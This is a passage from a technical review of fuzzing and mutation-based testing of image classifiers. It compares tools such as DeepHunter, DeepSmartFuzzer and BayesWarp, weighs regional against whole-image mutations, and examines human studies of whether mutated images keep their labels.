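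DeepHunter found the most errors on LeNet-1, in 9.8% of its images compared with 8.4% for the SPEA2 method. Li and colleagues suggest that DeepHunter's rotations and shifts sometimes destroyed an image's meaning and so produced errors that shouldn't count, but they did not have people check the images. The rotations might also have exposed real weaknesses that brightness changes miss. Nor does their explanation account for DeepSmartFuzzer, which used no affine operators and still found more errors than the SPEA2 method on the same network. The gap of 14 errors between DeepHunter and the SPEA2 method may be due to chance, which typically produces a difference of about 13 in a single run.

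Demir and colleagues counted errors only for their own tool, and only on LeNet-1, so the 17% and 6% rates given earlier can't show that tree search finds more errors than random fuzzing.

### Were some seeds wrong already?

DeepHunter's designers removed seeds that the network had already misclassified, as did Vekariya and colleagues, because fuzzing a known failure reveals nothing new. Neither Demir and colleagues nor Li and colleagues describe this step.

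This matters most for CIFAR-CNN, which classifies only 77.7% of its test images correctly. In a random sample of 1,024 seeds, it would misclassify about 229 before any mutation. If those seeds were kept and remained misclassified after mutation, they would make up about a third of the 662 errors credited to the SPEA2 method. LeNet-1, which is 98.3% accurate, would misclassify about 17 of every 1,000 seeds, which could account for more than a quarter of the 59 errors that Demir and colleagues found under boundary coverage.

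The problem may also be larger for VGG16 than it looks. Its listed accuracy of 92.8% resembles a top-5 score, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The network's single best guess is right less often.

If all the tools drew seeds in the same way, seeds that the classifier already misclassified would inflate their error counts by similar amounts. The ranking of the tools could still be correct, but their error rates would be too high. Li and colleagues' pseudocode also puts error-triggering images back into the seed queue, so the tool can count the same mistake several times if it mutates such an image again.

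### What the search costs

A search must run the network and calculate coverage for every attempt, including those it later discards. In Li and colleagues' timings, DeepHunter and TensorFuzz were fastest because they choose at random. On the small digit networks, DeepSmartFuzzer and the many-objective methods finished within 20 minutes of one another. On VGG19, the differences reached almost 250 minutes, and the slowest method, which used the genetic algorithm NSGA-III, took nearly 800 minutes.

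Li and colleagues ran DeepSmartFuzzer three times, once for each criterion, and reported only the time of the slowest run. This favours DeepSmartFuzzer if the tester wants all three criteria, but is fair if one is enough. They did not give the random tools the extra time that the searches used, so the results don't show whether a longer random run would have caught up.

The choice of reward may affect running time more than the choice of search algorithm. Vekariya and colleagues found that fuzzing with k-multisection coverage took more than two days on average over four image collections. A criterion based on how images cluster by class in one of the network's internal layers took about two hours and gave comparable coverage. A tree search that needs 200 attempts per batch would benefit greatly from such a fast reward, but neither local tool has used one.

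### Searching for mild changes that do damage

Both local tools reward coverage and use strength only as a limit. An image just inside the limit is as acceptable as one that has barely changed, so the search will select the stronger mutation if it reaches more new activity.

A search can also treat strength as something to minimise. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searched for combinations of changes that reduce accuracy as much as possible while keeping the inputs close to the originals. For images, it combined speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, each at six levels including zero, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. It used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that compares candidates by dominance, so a mild combination is kept if no other combination reduces accuracy more with as little change. The tester then has a range of strengths to inspect.

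There were only 1,296 combinations, so Arif and colleagues tried them all to check whether the search had found all the best ones. The search found them up to 2.15 times faster than other searches, but it still had to try 36% to 89% of the combinations, depending on the task. In their image experiment, coverage scores did not reliably identify the best combinations, which casts doubt on using coverage as a reward.

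Their method changes whole images, and one of its measures of closeness is average structural similarity, which can stay high even when a single region is ruined. But the same kind of check would work for local mutations. With nine regions and 30 changes, a tester could run all 270 single mutations on a batch and see whether 200 attempts at tree search find anything better.

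## Which part of the image should be changed?

A search can choose only among the regions that the tester defines. Demir and colleagues use nine equal squares, in the same places on every image. A tester could also treat the whole image as a single region, or outline the parts of each image that the classifier relies on most.

### One part or the whole picture

Changing only one region leaves the rest of the picture intact. If a tester ruins one ninth of a photograph, a person can often still name the object from the other eight ninths, unless the whole object fits inside the ruined ninth.

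Local changes can also affect convolutional networks in ways that uniform changes cannot. The first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter calculates a weighted sum of a few neighbouring pixels. For example, one filter might subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. A uniform brightness change doesn't alter that difference unless pixel values are clipped. If the tester brightens only one region, the filter's output changes along the region's border, and later layers combine a bright part with a normal one.

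A local change can also survive preprocessing that removes a uniform one. If a system subtracts each picture's mean pixel value before classifying it, adding 90 to every pixel makes no difference. Adding 90 to one ninth of the picture raises the mean by 10, so the changed ninth ends up 80 higher and the rest 10 lower.

These arguments suggest that local changes test different classifier behaviour, but not that they find more errors. Whole-image changes also imitate some common conditions better, such as dusk or an out-of-focus camera.

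### Does changing a region break up the picture?

*Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* makes the main criticism of regional mutation, which is that DeepSmartFuzzer "deconstructs" images. The paper supports this with example pictures but no ratings from independent judges. It also presents a rival test generator, DeepWalk, which makes new images with a generative network instead of editing pixels.

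The paper also gives two automatic scores for mutated ImageNet photographs, both based on an older classifier called Inception. The Inception Score is high when that classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the classifier's internal outputs for two sets of images:

*FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2·(C₁C₂)^½)*

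Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the mean outputs for the two sets, *C₁* and *C₂* are the covariance matrices of those outputs, and *Tr* is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the mutated set is statistically closer to the original.

| Tool | What it changes | Inception Score | FID | ImageNet accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | the image's compressed code | 33.9 | 54.3 | 83.3% |
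| DeepSmartFuzzer | one region at a time | 23.2 | 67.1 | 72.9% |
| DeepHunter | the whole image | 21.2 | 70.1 | 78.9% |
| TensorFuzz | the whole image | 21.2 | 75.1 | 78.3% |
| DeepTest | the whole image | 10.5 | 119.9 | 72.2% |

On both scores, the regional tool did slightly better than the three tools that edit whole images. This doesn't support the claim that working by region damages pictures more, but it doesn't refute it either, because neither score measures whether a picture still matches its label. If a mutation turned every 3 into an 8 and every 8 into a 3, the FID could stay close to 0 although every label was wrong. The Inception Score depends on a classifier's confidence, so it can fall when pictures are easy for people to recognise but hard for classifiers, and those are the pictures a tester hopes to find. The paper also uses SSIM, but only to check that DeepWalk had not reproduced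 its training images.

The last column gives stronger evidence against changing regions. The researchers retrained a ResNet-50 network, which had an accuracy of 76.2%, on the images from each tool that triggered errors, giving each image its seed's label. DeepHunter's images raised the accuracy by 2.7 points, while DeepSmartFuzzer's lowered it by 3.3. The paper's explanation is that regional changes can break objects, so the old labels no longer fit.

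Labels that no longer match the images could cause such a drop, but so could correctly labelled images that don't look like ordinary photographs, such as images with hard-edged squares. The tools also supplied different numbers of images, about 7,500 from DeepHunter and 4,000 from DeepSmartFuzzer. On CIFAR-10, DeepSmartFuzzer's images lowered accuracy only from 93.77% to 93.73%, a difference of four test images in 10,000.

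Neither approach consistently found more errors. The researchers tested ten networks, using five designs on each of two image collections. When plain neuron coverage or TensorFuzz coverage guided the search, DeepHunter found more errors than DeepSmartFuzzer on all ten. When a newer criterion based on how each layer's outputs are distributed guided it, DeepSmartFuzzer found more on six. Its errors on the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-50 were also spread more evenly over the wrong classes, scoring 95 out of 100 against DeepHunter's 74.

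Both tools used the same limit on pixel changes, α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, which the paper describes as DeepHunter's default. But the tools differed in more than the area they changed, as in Demir and colleagues' own experiments.

### DeepXplore's rectangles

Local changes predate DeepSmartFuzzer. In 2017, Pei and colleagues let DeepXplore alter images under a choice of constraints. The lighting constraint made every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount. Another constraint confined the changes to a rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens, and a third added several small black blocks to imitate dirt. The tool used the network's gradients to choose changes within these limits.

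The rectangle's position can strongly affect how many misclassifications a tool finds. In *XMutant*, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) ran DeepXplore on 2,000 handwritten digits with the rectangle in the upper left of the image. It produced only 44 misclassified images, or about 2%. DLFuzz, a related tool without this restriction, caused misclassifications for 60% of the digits. Chen and colleagues attribute DeepXplore's low rate to the rectangle's position, which is plausible because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame and their upper left corner is usually black. The tools differ in other ways too, so position may not explain the whole gap.

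A three-by-three grid avoids the worst of this problem because it covers the whole image, and the search can move on from an empty corner, though only after some wasted attempts there. The grid also ignores the shapes in the picture, so a bird's head may be split across four cells.

### Finding the region that the classifier relies on

Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, fit the region to each image instead. Their tool, BayesWarp, starts from a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's decision. It turns the map into a region in four steps:

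1. It keeps the 10% of pixels with the highest saliency, about 78 pixels in an MNIST digit.
2. It joins pixels that touch, including at their corners, into groups. It discards groups smaller than 25 pixels in digits or 250 in ImageNet photographs.
3. It draws the smallest upright box around each group. It merges two boxes if their overlap is more than 30% of their combined area, or if their centres are less than 6 pixels apart.
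4. It ranks the boxes by the total saliency inside them and adds them in that order until they cover up to 60% of the image.

The final region can be much larger than the 10% of pixels it started from. A diagonal streak of 28 pixels may need a box of about 200 pixels, a quarter of a digit image. The 60% limit is generous, since it allows more area than five cells of a three-by-three grid. The effect of the merging distance also varies greatly with image size, because 6 pixels is a fifth of a digit's width but less than 3% of a photograph's.

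Saliency maps vary with the method used to compute them, and Duan and colleagues tried three. Grad-CAM uses the network's later feature maps and gives coarse regions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one and gives finer but more scattered regions. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image to produce a more stable map. On LeNet-4, 47% of the seed digits led to errors with SmoothGrad, compared with 38% with Grad-CAM and 36% with Integrated Gradients. On ImageNet, however, Integrated Gradients produced the most errors.

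### A pattern of light and shade

BayesWarp lays a coarse grid over the region, gives each cell a number to add to the pixels there, and interpolates between the numbers. For example, if the two left-hand values of a two-by-two grid are 0 and the two right-hand values are 40, the added brightness rises smoothly from left to right and reaches 20 halfway across. BayesWarp has no contrast or blur operator.

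The grid is two by two for CIFAR-10 and four by four for ImageNet, where 16 numbers set a soft pattern of light and shade. For MNIST the grid has a single cell, so the tool brightens or darkens the whole region by one amount. Interpolation smooths the pattern inside the region, but the paper describes no fading at the region's border, so a hard edge can remain there.

The limits on mutation strength are loose. BayesWarp lets pixel values exceed the normal range by 10% at each end, so on the usual 0–255 scale they can run from −25.5 to 280.5. Saving such an image typically clips those values, so the network may classify the saved image differently than it did during the test.

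The bound also doesn't limit how far a pixel moves from its original value, so a pixel could go from 0 to 255. The tool limits the accumulated grid values as well, but the paper doesn't give that limit.

The paper is unclear about how quickly changes build up. Its formulas add only the newest step to the image in each round, but its pseudocode adds the running total. After three steps of +5, the formulas give a total change of 15, while the pseudocode gives 5 + 10 + 15 = 30.

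### Guessing the result before running the network

BayesWarp chooses the grid values by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to decide what to try next. It aims at one wrong class at a time, starting with the one that the network considers most likely for the seed. Let *o* be the network's confidence in the original class and *t* its confidence in the target class. The score to maximise is

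*f = λ·t − (1 − λ)·o, with λ = t/(t + o)*

Duan and colleagues present *λ* as an adaptive weight that shifts the emphasis from lowering *o* to raising *t* as the search proceeds. But the weights cancel out:

*f = (t² − o²)/(t + o) = t − o*

The score is therefore just the difference between the two confidences. It is −0.85 when *o* is 0.90 and *t* is 0.05, and 0 when they are equal. This is a sensible goal, but the adaptive weighting adds nothing to it.

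In each round, the tool draws 32 random steps and uses its model to predict the score after each one and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It picks the step with the highest sum of predicted score and uncertainty. For example, a step with a predicted score of −0.40 and an uncertainty of 0.20 beats one with −0.30 and 0.05, because its sum of −0.20 is higher than −0.25. The tool then runs the network on the new image and updates the model. If the score has hardly improved, the tool adds a little random noise.

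When the attempts for one target class run out, the tool returns to the seed and aims at the next class. This is meant to produce different kinds of errors instead of many versions of one.

### The same search with and without a region

Duan and colleagues also ran BayesWarp on whole images, with the rest of the method unchanged. This is a better test of regions than the comparison between DeepHunter and DeepSmartFuzzer. They used 100 correctly classified seeds from each image collection and allowed 10,000 mutations per seed. In this table, the number before each slash is for the selected region and the one after it is for the whole image:

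| Network | Images | Seeds with at least one error | FID | Similarity to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 47% / 29% | 53 / 108 | 0.92 / 0.79 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 49% / 26% | 68 / 145 | 0.92 / 0.77 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 100% / 54% | 77 / 172 | 0.92 / 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 100% / 59% | 67 / 140 | 0.93 / 0.79 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 100% / 46% | 81 / 213 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
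| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 100% / 52% | 90 / 200 | 0.92 / 0.76 |

The last column shows how similar each mutated image is to its seed, as measured by CLIP. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so identical images score 1.

The better FID and similarity are unsurprising, since an image with at least 40% of its area protected should usually stay closer to the seed. The higher error rates are more interesting because the tool changed less of the picture to produce them.

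The results still don't show that saliency makes a region effective. Showing that would have required a third version of the tool that changed a randomly placed region of the same size. Some errors may come from the region's border, which whole-image changes don't create. The grid also covers a smaller area when confined to a region, so the same 16 numbers can describe finer patterns there.

Another result in the same experiment is hard to believe. When the researchers replaced Bayesian optimisation with random choice, the number of errors fell to 5.0% of the full tool's number on all six networks. Six separate measurements would rarely agree so closely. The size of the drop is also odd for MNIST, where the grid has only one value, because 10,000 random tries should cover its range quite thoroughly. Until someone explains these figures, there is reason for some caution about the rest of the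 table too.

BayesWarp's advantage over other tools depends on the measure. Both BayesWarp and NSGen, an earlier tool that mutates whole images, found errors from every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet seed. But BayesWarp's error-triggering images stayed closer to their seeds, with 71% scoring at least 0.8 for similarity, compared with 58% for NSGen.

No human checked the labels. A high CLIP score is weak evidence that an image kept its label, particularly for digits, because a 3 and an 8 are both white strokes on black and may score as similar. Even by CLIP's measure, 7% of BayesWarp's error-triggering images scored below 0.6.

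### Where to change, and in which direction

XMutant also uses saliency maps, but it bends the strokes of handwritten digits instead of changing contrast, brightness or blur. It represents a digit's outline as a set of control points and moves one at a time. Its results are still relevant to the choice of region because Chen and colleagues tested the choice of where to mutate separately from the choice of direction.

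XMutant assigns each pixel to a control point. It gives more weight to points with high saliency close by, and picks a point at random according to these weights. It then moves the point towards the centre of the saliency around it. After each move it calculates a new map, whereas BayesWarp keeps the region that it found on the seed. The comparison tool, DeepJanus, chooses both the point and the direction at random. The table shows the share of nearly 2,000 digits that the network misclassified within a given number of moves, using SmoothGrad maps:

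| Method | 100 moves | 200 moves | 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random point, random direction | 6% | 15% | 70% |
| Point chosen by saliency, random direction | 11% | 24% | 78% |
| Point and direction chosen by saliency | 44% | 77% | 99% |

After 200 moves, choosing the place by saliency had added 9 percentage points, and choosing the direction had added another 53. If the same pattern holds for local brightness changes, a tester may gain more by working out whether to lighten or darken a region than by outlining it precisely. Nobody seems to have tested this, and moving a stroke is a different kind of change from altering brightness.

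Ten people then judged a sample of the misclassified digits. They recognised about 90% as digits but only about 70% as the original digit, so roughly 20% looked like some other digit.

DeepJanus did worse on both counts, although it chose its points at random. A likely reason is that it needed more moves to cause an error, so the digits had changed more by the time the error occurred. Changing the most influential part of an image can thus be safer for the label than changing parts at random, if the tool stops as soon as the prediction changes. BayesWarp, however, keeps mutating an image after the first error to collect more errors.

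### When the influential region is the object

A good classifier recognises a bird by features such as its head or wings, so its saliency map will highlight them. People also need to see these features to recognise the bird, so the better the classifier, the more often a saliency-guided tool will damage the evidence for the label. If the classifier relies on the background, the tool may change only leaves or sky, and the label will still be correct.

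*To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2021) measures how often classifiers rely on the background. It mutates ImageNet photographs in which a box marks the labelled object. An object-preserving mutation fills everything outside the box with a flat colour, and an object-corrupting mutation fills the box instead. These are not contrast or blur mutations, but they show how much the position of a change matters.

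Each kind has its own metamorphic relation. If the object stays visible, the predicted class should stay the same. If the fill covers the object, the class should change, or the network should at least become less certain. They measured certainty by how far the top class led the second. They repeated each test with black, grey and white, and counted a violation if at least two of the three colours violated the relation.

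They tested 18 classifiers, all now old, using only photographs that each had classified correctly. Removing the background but keeping the object changed the prediction for 8.8% to 18.8% of these photographs, depending on the network. For 0.6% to 2.0%, the prediction stayed the same, with at least as much confidence, after the object was removed. ResNet101, for instance, still classified a photograph as a goldfinch when a plain rectangle covered the bird.

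Two graduate students checked samples from three of the networks. They confirmed that the object was still visible in 96.4% of cases where removing the background had changed the answer. For the opposite test, they confirmed only 64.1% of cases. Most of the rejected photographs contained a second object of the same kind outside the box, such as another sweet in a picture of confectionery.

As long as one labelled object stays intact, the label holds whatever happens elsewhere in the image, even if other objects have no box. A tester can therefore make strong changes outside the box with little risk of losing the label. One exception is a box that covers only part of the object, such as the hub of a car wheel but not the tyre.

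The exact rates depend on the fill colours. When Tian and colleagues tested VGG16 with 15 colours instead of three, the number of answers that changed without the background rose from 5,394 to 6,612. A flat red background is also unlike the photographs the network was trained on, so some answers may have changed because of the fill, not because the network needed the background. Darkening or blurring the background would be a milder test.

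Networks were more likely to depend on the background when the object was small, and the researchers advise particular care when it fills less than 30% of the image. Local mutations are also riskier with small objects, because a ball that covers 3% of a photograph fits easily inside one cell of a three-by-three grid.

### Matching the strength to the place

A tester who has object boxes can compare them with the saliency map. If the influential region lies outside the box, a strong change there is fairly safe, and any error suggests that the network relied on the surroundings. If the region lies inside the box, the change has to be mild, and a person should check the errors. Where a data set has no boxes, an object detector can supply them, but its mistakes will affect the limits set on how strong each change can be.

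Changing the black background of a handwritten digit can show that a network reacts to grey squares, but any change to the ink affects the only evidence for the label. A tester could still leave the parts that distinguish one digit from another unchanged, such as the gaps on the left side of a 3, but a saliency map is likely to highlight those same parts.

A saliency map is also specific to one network. Tian and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that, of the photographs on which at least one network depended on the background, 32% caused this problem for only one network and fewer than 3% caused it for all 18. A tool that uses saliency to choose regions will therefore give each network different test images. This is useful for finding one network's weaknesses, but it makes error counts hard to compare between networks. For a comparison, a fixed grid with the same mutations for every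 network is fairer, even if it wastes some attempts on empty corners.

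## Can people still recognise the mutated images?

Limiting pixel changes makes an image more likely to keep its label, but only people can confirm that it did. Xie and colleagues reported in 2019 that DeepHunter's mutations kept the seed's meaning with "up to a 98% validity ratio". They gave the same figure without "up to" in the conference programme, so 98% may be either the overall ratio or the highest of several.

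The abstract gives no average, number of judges or sampling method. It also doesn't separate images mutated once from those mutated many times, which are more likely to have lost their label. DeepHunter measures accumulated change from the seed, which should help, but the 98% figure doesn't show how much it helps.

In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a shorter paper on the tool, Xie, Chen and colleagues base the limit of one affine step on their experience. They report no human judgements of repeated contrast, brightness and blur changes, so this paper doesn't settle the question either.

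### Valid images and valid errors

Even if 98% of all mutated images were valid, the share among error-triggering images could be much lower. Suppose a fuzzer makes 10,000 images of digits and 200 of them are unreadable. A classifier with ten classes can only guess at the unreadable ones, so it will get about 180 of them wrong. If it also misclassifies 5% of the 9,800 readable images, that adds 490 errors, and about 27% of all the errors come from unreadable images.

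With a better classifier, unreadable images make up a larger share of the errors. If it misclassifies only 1% of the readable digits, they produce 98 errors, and unreadable images account for 65% of all errors. Riccio and Tonella mention a similar result from their earlier human study, in which error-triggering images were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good.

Their later comparison of test generators is therefore more useful to a tester, because people judged only images that had already fooled a network.

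### Five generators and 220 judges

Riccio and Tonella collected 100 error-triggering images from each of five generators for handwritten digits, and another 100 from each for house numbers. For ImageNet photographs, they collected 20 from each of four generators. Every digit image started as a 5, and every photograph started as a picture of a pizza.

The judges were 220 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and two of them judged each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or answered that the picture was not a digit. For photographs, they chose one of four answers: "pizza", the network's wrong answer, another real object, or no real object. Each survey also contained one easy image to catch people who weren't paying attention.

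In this table, the first number is the share of images that people judged valid, leaving out those on which the two judges disagreed. The second is the share of valid images that kept the seed's label.

| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels, through patches, squares or overall brightness | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
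| DLFuzz | pixels, through slight noise | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | an image's compressed code | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | early layers of an image-generating network | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | the outline of a digit's strokes | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

On handwritten digits, the tools that edit pixels lost far fewer labels than the two that use generative networks. This makes sense because a generative network can turn a 5 into a well-formed 6, while noise or a change in brightness is more likely to leave a damaged 5.

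Of the five, DeepXplore is most like a fuzzer that changes contrast, brightness and blur. Roughly 74% of its handwritten digits, 61% of its house numbers and 85% of its photographs were both valid and correctly labelled, based on multiplying its two shares. So about a quarter of its apparent errors on handwritten digits were not mistakes by the network.

Riccio and Tonella single out DeepXplore's overall brightness operator, which turned some seed images almost completely white or black. They recommend limiting the total distance from the seed. DeepHunter already does this, so people may well recognise its images more often than DeepXplore's.

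### Were the house numbers readable to begin with?

The 50% label loss for DLFuzz on house numbers is suspicious. DLFuzz adds only slight noise, and on handwritten digits it changed 1% of the labels. Similar noise seems unlikely to turn half of the valid house numbers into other digits.

A more likely explanation is that people struggled to read some of the originals. These are crops 32 pixels square, and some include part of a neighbouring digit. Riccio and Tonella report no results for unmutated house numbers, so we can't tell how much harder the mutations made them to read.

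The two judges also disagreed on the validity of 24% to 32% of the house numbers, depending on the generator, and the study discarded those images. For DeepXplore, both judges accepted 52 of the 100 images, both rejected 16 and they split on 32. The reported 77% is 52 out of the 68 images they agreed on. It would be 52% if the disputed images counted as invalid and 84% if they counted as valid.

The study may overestimate how often mutated images kept their labels, because each survey had about ten images, nearly all made from the same class. A judge who had just read several 5s may have been more likely to see another one. The study also has no results for digits such as 8, which a dark patch on the left could turn into a 3.

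### Can software do the judging?

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from that code. The autoencoder is trained on the same images as the classifier under test, and it tends to rebuild images unlike them less accurately. The validator rejects an image if the rebuilding error is too large.

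The validators DAIV and SelfOracle set their thresholds differently. Besides valid images, DAIV needs a set of images that should count as invalid, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and it uses the threshold that best separates the two sets. SelfOracle needs only the training images. It fits a statistical curve to their rebuilding errors and rejects any image whose error is above a threshold, which Riccio and Tonella set so that it would reject 0.01% of ordinary images.

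They describe the validators as a "good match" with human judgement, at 78% accuracy on average. But that average hides what happened with DeepXplore's handwritten digits, the case most relevant to brightness changes. The judges agreed on the validity of 93 of these digits:

| | People judged valid | People judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV accepted | 10 | 18 |
| DAIV rejected | 65 | 0 |
| SelfOracle accepted | 15 | 18 |
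| SelfOracle rejected | 60 | 0 |

Both validators accepted all 18 digits that people couldn't recognise and rejected most of those that people could. DAIV's recommendations were wrong 89% of the time.

Some readable digits are wrongly rejected because MNIST digits have a pure black background, so a digit on a partly grey background is unlike anything in the training images. The wrong acceptances are harder to explain. Nearly black pictures may be easy to rebuild because most of any MNIST image is black, but this wouldn't explain why nearly white ones are accepted.

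A local fuzzer could run into both problems. A validator may wrongly reject a digit image because the fuzzer brightened an empty corner into a grey square, and may accept one where the fuzzer darkened the ink until the digit disappeared.

The 78% is also less impressive than it seems, because people judged most of the images valid. A program that accepted every image would have agreed with them on 96% of the handwritten digits, 81% of the house numbers and 88% of the photographs, averaged across generators. Both validators did accept every photograph.

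A better measure of the validators is how many invalid images they rejected. Across the whole study, people agreed that 95 images were invalid. DAIV rejected 40 of these and SelfOracle 29. Most of these rejections were of DeepJanus's house numbers, which are black-and-white tracings. The validators rejected almost all of those tracings, including the 46 that people could read. Of the other 65 invalid images, DAIV rejected 10 and SelfOracle none.

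Even a perfect validator of this kind would not check the label. If a mutation turns an 8 into a clean 3, the result looks like an ordinary training image and should pass.

### More errors, but fewer good ones per hundred

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar study with 364 judges, again two per image. The study compared three kinds of image-generating network on digits, house numbers, small colour photographs and two ImageNet classes. Its results are useful here because the researchers varied mutation strength and then asked people about the images. However, the results don't show how safe contrast, brightness and blur mutations are, because none of the generators changes those properties directly.

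Each generator searched for errors by nudging an image's compressed code. The researchers ran every search at two strengths, with the larger starting step ten times the smaller. Adding up their results over all generators and tasks gives:

| | Small starting step | Large starting step |
|---|---|---|
| Error-triggering images | 715 | 1,104 |
| Judged valid by both people | 490 | 687 |
| Valid and with the seed's label | 271 | 363 |
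| Share of errors that were usable | 38% | 33% |

The larger step produced 389 more errors but only 92 more usable ones, so a tester who counts errors automatically would overestimate the benefit about fourfold. The larger step might still be worthwhile for a tester with plenty of people to check the images.

The effect of mutation strength varied. On house numbers, the large step cut the share of valid images from a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, from 39% to 23%. For teddy bears, it raised the share of valid images for all three kinds of network. This may be partly because the search doubled its step whenever it stopped making progress, so a run that began with a small step could still end with large changes. The size of the first step is therefore a poor guide to how much the final image has changed, and this also applies to repeated local mutations.

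These percentages look worse than Riccio and Tonella's partly because Maryam and colleagues kept disputed images in the total when they calculated validity. The share of images that kept their label also varied by class. With the small step, 93% of the diffusion model's valid pizza images kept their label, compared with only 49% of its valid teddy bear images.

### A perfect score for contrast

Wang and colleagues asked people directly about a contrast change, as part of a study of whether multimodal language models, which handle both text and pictures, could mutate images as well as conventional software. They recruited 20 PhD students with software testing experience, trained each for half an hour, and assigned two to each type of mutation. Each type had 50 seed images.

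The students saw the seed and the mutated image together and scored the mutation's validity from 0 to 5. Conventional contrast change scored 5.0 and rotation scored 4.9. The students also gave contrast change 4.9 for whether the requested change had happened and 5.0 for whether everything else had stayed the same.

This is good evidence that an ordinary increase in contrast leaves a photograph looking sensible, but weaker evidence that the label still applies, because the students could see the original and were not asked to name the object. People recognise a spaniel in a damaged picture much more easily when they have just seen a clear copy.

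The students also rated contrast images in general, but testers care most about the ones that cause errors. When the researchers ran three classifiers on mutated images, contrast changes triggered faults in 6.0% to 8.4% of cases. A few images in that small group could be hard to recognise even though the average rating was near-perfect.

A high validity score can also mean that hardly anything changed. When the researchers asked InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, to increase contrast, its images scored 4.9 for validity but only 1.2 for having made the change. Any mutation can score well if it is weak enough, so a validity score means little without the mutation's strength.

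### Measuring where recognition fails

Researchers can vary the strength of a distortion and record when people stop recognising the picture. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this for 14 kinds of distortion, including brightness and several blurs, but did not test contrast on its own.

Their experiment had 7,718 participants on Mechanical Turk and drew on an earlier design by Geirhos and co-authors. Each person saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds and had to choose one of 16 everyday categories. A burst of visual noise separated the photographs. Nobody saw the same photograph twice, even in a different condition, so they couldn't rely on remembering a clear version. The participants gave about 70,000 answers on distorted photographs and 50,000 on originals.

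The researchers did not plot accuracy against the operator's setting, because the same setting affects different pictures differently. They used visual information fidelity, or VIF, which estimates how much of the information that a person could extract from the original remains in the distorted version. The amount of visual change is

*Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF)*

Δ is 0 for an untouched picture and 1 for a picture with no usable information left. VIF can exceed 1 when a change improves the picture, and Δ is then 0.

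For every distortion, people's accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and much faster after it. For uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, the turning point came at a Δ of about 0.8. Five kinds of blur, including median and Gaussian, gave similar curves with no statistically significant differences, so one human experiment could serve for all five. Brightness and motion blur each had its own curve.

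People coped well with median blur, averaging about 84% accuracy over the whole range of Δ. This average is calculated from the published results for ResNet-50, which averaged 53.2%. Shen and colleagues also give it a human-relative score of 0.635. For a network that never beats people at any strength, that score is its average accuracy divided by theirs, so people averaged 0.532/0.635.

That average also sets a minimum for their accuracy at any particular strength. The fitted curve can only fall, so the average would be highest if people scored 100% below a Δ of 0.5 and then kept their score at 0.5 for all stronger mutations. To average 84%, they must have been right at least 68% of the time at 0.5, and the real figure was probably well above that.

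The gap between 84% and 53% is where a tester should look for errors, because people could still recognise many of those pictures when the network could not. Shen and colleagues tested 21 networks and found that the gap was largest for blur. The best of the 21 came closer to human performance than ResNet-50, which is an old network.

### Turning a curve into a limit

A tester could use such a curve to set mutation strength. For uniform noise, human accuracy drops quickly once Δ passes 0.8, so a cautious tester might set the limit at 0.7. The fuzzer would then calculate VIF for every mutated image and reject any below 0.3. If the same noise setting produced one image with a VIF of 0.45 (Δ = 0.55) and another with a VIF of 0.12 (Δ = 0.88), only the first would pass. Blur and brightness would need limits from their own curves.

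The limit would be based on how well people recognise the images and would adjust to each picture, unlike a fixed cap on pixel changes. But the curve shows average accuracy over many photographs. If people are right 90% of the time at the chosen limit, every picture might confuse one person in ten, which is harmless, or a tenth of the pictures might be unrecognisable to everyone, which would give one test image in ten a useless label.

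The experiment's design also introduces two opposing errors. The limit may be too strict because participants saw each image for only a fifth of a second, and they would probably have recognised more with longer to look. It may also be too loose for ImageNet, because participants only had to choose among 16 broad categories. A person can still recognise a blurred animal as a dog after losing the details that distinguish its breed, and ImageNet has about 120 classes for dog breeds.

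Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, had earlier proposed basing limits on human perception. Their method searches for the range of an operator's settings that leaves perception unchanged. Their example used an image-quality formula instead of people, and by its scores Gaussian noise on a street scene was invisible up to a variance of 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for such settings, that is a standard deviation of 0.26, or 66 grey levels out of 255, which anyone would notice. A tester should check a formula's limits with real viewers before relying on them.

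### Nobody has tested the regions

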